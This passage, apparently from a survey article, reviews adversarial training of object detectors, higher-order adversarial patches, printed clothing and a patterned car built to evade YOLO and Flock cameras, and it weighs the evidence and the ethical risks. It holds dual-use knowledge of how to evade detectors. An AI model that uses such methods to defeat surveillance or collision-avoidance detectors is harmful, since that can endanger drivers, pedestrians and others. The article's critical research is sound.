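| EBAD | 68.7% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% |

Training on the mixture worked almost as well against each attack as training on that attack alone, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than 3 points. When unaltered images replaced some of the attacked ones, leaving only a quarter attacked, a detector trained on a third attack, CAA, gained about 2 points on unaltered images, but its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

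Winter and colleagues appear to have tested the hardened detectors on images made for the original YOLOv3, not on new attacks. Further training on ordinary images alone raised mAP under a weaker EBAD attack from 22.0% to 48.7%. They attribute this to training on pictures more like those in the test, but it could also have happened because the weights had changed and the attack had not. Their results are good evidence for mixing attacks in training, but they don't show how well the hardened detectors would withstand an adaptive attack, and they don't cover patches.

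The same study found that attacks transferred poorly to DINO, a recent transformer-based detector. Images that OSFD had optimised on YOLOv3 cut the mAP of FCOS by 92.6% but DINO's by only 27.3%. Winter and colleagues describe this as a gap between convolutional and transformer architectures. Their figures suggest that a transformer architecture alone does not explain the gap, because the same images cut the mAP of DETR, an older transformer detector, by 89.5%. They also cut the mAP of a Mask R-CNN by 85.5%, even though its backbone is a smaller version of DINO's. The study did not optimise any attack on DINO itself, so DINO's resistance to attacks optimised on it remains unknown.

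Adversarial training can also protect a detector from attacks that slow it down by overloading NMS. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) describes a version that focuses on the background, where phantom boxes appear, and uses the objectness loss as a proxy for the delay. This method would need a different loss for YOLOv8 and other detectors without an objectness score.

### Repeated rounds of patches and hardened detectors

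An attacker can optimise a new patch against a hardened detector, and the defender can then train on that patch too. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this exchange with a mid-sized YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. A first-order patch is optimised against the ordinary detector, and training on it gives a first-order detector. A second-order patch is optimised against the first-order detector, and so on. The team trained detectors up to the fifth order and made patches up to the sixth.

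The researchers optimised the patches on INRIA photographs, using the raw confidences from both of YOLOv10's heads. They then trained the detector for 100 passes over COCO, with a 25% chance of a patch on each person. They ran the experiment in four settings, which differed in the number of patches per round and in whether the detector also trained on patches from earlier rounds.

| New patches per round | Patches used in training | Outcome |
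|---|---|---|
| One | Latest round only | The detectors resisted first-order patches better than the original did, but later patches worked well against them |
| Three | Latest round only | The detectors resisted patches like those they had just trained on, but lost some resistance to earlier ones |
| One | All rounds so far | The detectors kept their resistance to earlier patches |
| Three | All rounds so far | Similar, with higher AP overall |

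For testing, Bayer and colleagues made four more patches per round that no detector had trained on. They put patches on about half of the people in the COCO validation images, and sometimes added one elsewhere as a distraction. In the first setting, hardening barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, where the stricter form of AP was 0.59 for the original detector and 0.58 or 0.59 for the hardened ones. With plain grey squares in place of patches, AP was 0.52, and in the first setting the optimised patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at worst.

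Later patches were stronger on average than first-order ones, but they did not improve steadily. Bayer and colleagues also tried them on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. When the hardened detectors had trained on all earlier patches, later patches tended to work better on the ordinary detectors, though unevenly. When the hardened detectors had trained only on the latest patches, second-order patches worked better than first-order ones, but patches after that tended to become less effective. The researchers suggest that the ordinary detectors may resemble the early detectors in the sequence more than the later ones.

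They conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches. Later detectors did better on average, but new patches still lowered their AP more than grey squares did. They tested only one model size, one class and one way of training, and their training patches were less varied than PBCAT's, so a better method might achieve more.

Ji and colleagues ran an earlier version of the same experiment in their work on Ad-YOLO. A patch made for the original YOLOv2 reduced its AP to 33.93%. After one, two and three rounds of adversarial training, AP under a newly made patch was 58.62%, 56.38% and 61.65% respectively, so most of the improvement came in the first round. Bayer and colleagues could not tell whether further rounds would eventually favour the defender, partly because each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise.

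## 2023 to 2026: printed patterns outside the laboratory

Most tests of these defences used patches pasted into image files. A printed pattern also has to work after ink, fabric, lighting, a lens and the camera's processing have altered it. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt and Wu and colleagues' posters had worked less well in front of a camera than in digital tests. Later studies measured the effects of size, angle and light separately. In 2026 an artist and a security researcher showed patterned clothing and a patterned car to the public.

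### A pattern that covers the whole shirt

In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) argued that published attacks had become more successful mainly because the patches had grown. He optimised two patches against YOLOv2 with a method based on that of Thys and colleagues, scaling one to 30% of the size of the person's box during optimisation and the other to 20%. He printed each patch on shirts at two sizes and filmed one person in each shirt from 2 metres away on a residential pavement, as the wearer turned about 20 degrees to each side. Each video gave about 200 frames, and the detection threshold was 0.4.

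| Shirt | Printed size | Success rate | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (control) | Not given | 0% | 0.83 |
| Patch optimised at 30% | 35 × 25 cm | 43% | 0.33 |
| Patch optimised at 30% | 25 × 19 cm | 22% | 0.50 |
| Patch optimised at 20% | 35 × 25 cm | 0% | 0.70 |
| Patch optimised at 20% | 25 × 19 cm | 2% | 0.64 |

Printing the better patch at about half the area halved its success rate. Area can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other patch hardly worked at either size. At the larger size, the two patches covered the same amount of fabric, but their success rates differed by 43 percentage points. Niederhut suggests that the optimiser may have difficulty finding useful gradients for a very small patch.

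He then optimised a small square that repeats across the whole garment, much as Hu, Huang and colleagues had done with their texture. On a T-shirt, this pattern had an 89% success rate against YOLOv2, compared with 42% for the single patch (43% in the earlier table). The comparison used only one wearer, one location and about six seconds of video per shirt.

The repeated pattern made for YOLOv2 never hid the wearer from YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN. A second pattern, made for YOLOv3, hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in every frame and from YOLOv2 in 53% of frames, but never from Faster R-CNN.

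Niederhut also printed three patterns from earlier papers, including those of Xu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. Each had a 0% success rate on all three detectors. This is weak evidence against the original results, because he copied the patterns from screenshots of the papers, which may have lost detail. His copy of Xu and colleagues' patch also seems to have been smaller than theirs, and their detection threshold of 0.7 was easier to beat than his. Still, anyone else who prints a pattern from a published paper could get the same result.

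### Detail that the camera loses

Reducing the video frames to half their width and height before detection lowered the repeated pattern's success rate from 89% to 79%, and reducing them to a quarter lowered it to 7%. Heavy JPEG compression lowered it to 74%. Niederhut suggests that resizing may smooth away details that the attack needs, or that his video software may resize images differently from the software he used in optimisation. The second explanation is plausible because YOLOv2 shrinks a large frame to a few hundred pixels across anyway.

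Distance also removes detail. If a picture is $W$ pixels wide and covers a horizontal angle $\theta$, an object of size $s$ at distance $d$ spans about

$$n=\frac{W}{2\tan(\theta/2)}\times\frac{s}{d}$$

pixels. Suppose a camera covers 60 degrees and the detector receives a picture 640 pixels wide. One of Niederhut's printed squares, 8 centimetres across, spans about 22 pixels at 2 metres but only 2 pixels at 20 metres. At 20 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall still spans about 47 pixels, which is often enough for a detector. The pattern can therefore become a blur while the person is still easy to detect. A test at 2 metres says little about a camera on a tall pole.

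### The same patch on paper and in software

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested a patch against YOLOv3 in a room and in digital copies of the scene to see which conditions a simulation reproduces well. They used Lee and Kolter's method, in which the patch sits beside objects and suppresses their detection without covering them. The scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person.

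| Condition | Printed patch | Digital patch |
|---|---|---|
| Larger patch | More effective | More effective, with a stronger effect than on paper |
| Tilted away from the camera by up to about 40° | Still worked | Still worked, with a stronger effect |
| Rotated in the plane of the picture by more than 20° | Stopped working | Stopped working |
| Overexposed picture | Stopped working | Unaffected |
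| Blue to magenta light | Stopped working | Slightly affected at most |

The simulation predicted the effects of size and angle fairly well, but not those of lighting. In one example with coloured light, mAP was 0.4 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one, so the simulation greatly overstated the attack's effect. The researchers had trained a small neural network to match the digital colours to the real scene as closely as possible, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the gap. A coloured lamp also changes reflections and shading, which recolouring an image does not reproduce.

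This limits what expectation over transformation can achieve, because it prepares a pattern only for conditions the attacker can simulate. The brightness result needs some caution because Schack and colleagues deliberately fixed the camera's exposure time, and a camera with automatic exposure would correct at least some of the excess light. Dimming the room made little difference.

The digital patch's effect also depended on its position, and it stopped suppressing detection of the tennis racket when placed about 400 pixels away. A patch worn on the body avoids this problem but must work despite folds and movement, which this experiment did not include.

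### Military vehicles at 1,000 to 4,500 metres

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) of TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested much longer distances using real video of nine military and civilian vehicles. They added a faint pattern digitally across every frame instead of printing one, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. An attacker would need access to the camera or its video stream to do this.

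The researchers trained YOLOv3 on the footage and optimised the pattern with Chow and colleagues' TOG method. A pattern made only from daytime infrared video at 1,500 metres cut average mAP at seven other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. The same pattern with its pixels shuffled lowered mAP by 16%, and random noise lowered it by less than 1%. At 4,500 metres mAP fell to 0, but it had been only 0.10 before the attack.

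These results don't show that a printed pattern would work from a kilometre away, because the pattern was added to the video and kept its full size and detail. A pattern painted on a vehicle would look smaller as the vehicle got farther away.

The tests show that an attack can depend closely on the camera. The table gives the average mAP loss for patterns made from video of two of the vehicles.

| Pattern made for | Tested on daytime infrared | Tested on night infrared | Tested on visible light |
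|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime infrared | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Night infrared | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Each type of video had its own trained copy of YOLOv3, so the poor transfer may come from differences between the copies as well as between the cameras. In practice an attacker would face both, since an organisation that uses a different camera often trains its detector on that camera's pictures.

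### Simon Weckert's shirt

Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist, designed a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. Koebler (2026) reports in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* that the cameras are Berlin's first police-run ones with object recognition. Weckert told him that such cameras can detect someone lying on the ground, which could lead the police to homeless people.

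Weckert runs YOLO on his own camera, reads its confidence score for detecting a person, and alters the pattern until the score drops. On a screen, Koebler saw the box labelled "PERSON" around him disappear when he put the patterned shirt in front of himself and come back when he pulled it away.

This is direct evidence that the shirt can work, but only under easy conditions. Koebler describes placing the shirt in front of his body, which is more like testing a poster than testing clothing on someone walking past. He doesn't mention trying an ordinary shirt in the same way, so some of the effect may have come from covering the body. His article also doesn't name the YOLO version or give a success rate.

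The police have not disclosed which software they use, so Weckert says he can't be certain that the shirt works on their cameras, only that it works on YOLO. He plans to release a new pattern for each new YOLO version.

The transfer results support his expectation that new versions will need new patterns. But camera operators don't necessarily install each new version, and they may train YOLO on their own pictures. Someone who wanted to avoid detection by a particular camera would need to know which model it runs, because a shirt designed for the newest version might not work against it.

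### Bill Swearingen's car

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, makes patterns for clothing and vehicles under the name noRecognition. On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, he and the video producers Donut Media presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of these patterns. They had driven it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose licence-plate readers also identify vehicles by features such as make, colour and damage. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective."

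The first reports relied on Swearingen's account. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Swearingen said the camera had recorded the car but had not classified it as a car.

The video gave a more mixed picture, as Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) described in September:

| Covering on the car | Result |
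|---|---|
| None | The camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the body | The camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect |
| Pattern on the body and windows | The camera did not trigger |

Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. If he is right, the pattern had to lower the confidence by only about 15 to 25 percentage points. Hiding the car from a detector with a threshold of 25% or 40% would usually require a much larger drop.

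The last result shows that the covered car could pass a real Flock camera without triggering it, which goes further than a test on downloaded software. But it doesn't establish that the optimised pattern was responsible. Covering the windows also hides one of a car's most recognisable features, so a plain wrap over the same areas might have worked too. Carscoops doesn't mention a test with a plain wrap or say how many times the team repeated the drive.

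Donut Media took part in the test, so its video is not an independent check. Neither Carscoops article quotes a reply from Flock. The exact detector in the camera is also unknown, which makes the result hard to compare with published tests on YOLO.

Swearingen told reporters that he had run about 31 million tests and had produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. According to TechSpot, these include software used in systems associated with Flock's readers. But a company can retrain open-source software on its own pictures, so a pattern that defeats the public version may not defeat the company's product.

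Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) makes clear that the tests were digital. In it, Swearingen calls beating a single model "a solved problem for me", but says he is still searching for one pattern that works across many models, so his result on 11 detectors does not mean that one shirt defeats all 11.

He also has a financial interest in the outcome, because he sells clothing and stickers printed with the patterns through Kickstarter. By the end of August the campaign had raised more than $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* (2026). He keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their detectors on them. This may keep the patterns useful for longer, but it makes them harder for outsiders to test.

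### From missed frames to a missed person

Success rates usually count single frames, but a camera may record someone for several seconds. Suppose a shirt hides its wearer in 89% of frames and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that the detector misses the person in all 30 frames of one second is

$$0.89^{30}\approx 0.03$$

A system that responds to any single detection would therefore find the person within a second 97% of the time. If it instead required three detections in a row, to avoid false alarms, it would do so only about 3% of the time. These figures are only illustrative because they treat frames as independent, whereas neighbouring frames in real video are nearly identical and misses come in long runs. The example still shows that the rule for combining frames can matter more than the success rate.

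Tracking software can also follow a person through short gaps in detection by predicting where the next box should appear, so an attack may need to prevent the first detection or create a gap long enough for the software to lose the person. Some researchers now optimise for this. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimised clothing over whole video sequences and reported that printed garments reliably suppressed detection indoors and outdoors.

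A second camera gives the system another angle, and perhaps another detector. Niederhut's YOLOv2 pattern had no success on YOLOv3, so a second camera running YOLOv3 would have detected the wearer. Thermal cameras also record heat, which ordinary ink doesn't control, and Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras use heat as well as shape. However, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that combines visible and thermal materials, and reports high success rates against detectors that use both kinds of image.

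Van Lier and colleagues point out that attacks on neural networks don't affect simpler software that detects movement. They also note that a detector that suddenly reports nothing could make its operators suspicious.

The patterns don't remove anyone from the recording, and most are conspicuous. Carscoops remarked that the Yaris would be easy to pick out of a million other cars. After an incident, investigators who already know the time and place could therefore find a patterned car or shirt more easily than an ordinary one. A shirt that hides a body from YOLO also leaves the face visible for later face recognition. But operators use detectors because nobody can watch every camera, so if the software raises no alarm, a person may never look at the footage.

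### Privacy, security testing and the risk to other people

Weckert and Swearingen both present their work as a way to resist surveillance. Swearingen wants to let people "opt out of being tracked", and says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might follow the participants. Weckert also wants to teach people how the cameras work. The shirt can serve that aim without working everywhere, because fooling one public detector shows that such systems make mistakes.

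The projects appeared during a wider backlash against Flock in the United States. Anderson (2026) reported in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* that Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, blocks a camera's view by holding up a sign on a long pole. This method works on any detector, but only while he is there to hold the sign.

The lack of testing is a serious problem for people who wear adversarial clothing for protection and not only as a protest. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. He was writing about face recognition, but the same concern applies to person detection. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), Albert, Delano and colleagues had already criticised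 researchers for public claims that went beyond their experiments, and warned that people who rely on an unreliable attack to avoid detection could face great danger. For example, a protester who walks past cameras in a shirt that doesn't work may be less safe than one who stays away from them.

These attacks also pose risks to others. Niederhut notes that people could use the attacks to enter sensitive areas unlawfully, and van Lier and colleagues warn that a military detector that misses a threat could endanger a crew. But van Lier and colleagues also say their tests could help developers build more robust detectors and recognise attacks.

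The clearest road danger in Swearingen's demonstration was that the version that worked covered the side windows and blocked the driver's view. A pattern could also, in principle, hide a car or a pedestrian from another vehicle's collision-avoidance system. This is unlikely for any particular vehicle because patterns made for one detector transfer poorly to others, but a pattern designed to work on many detectors, which Swearingen is looking for, would make it more likely.
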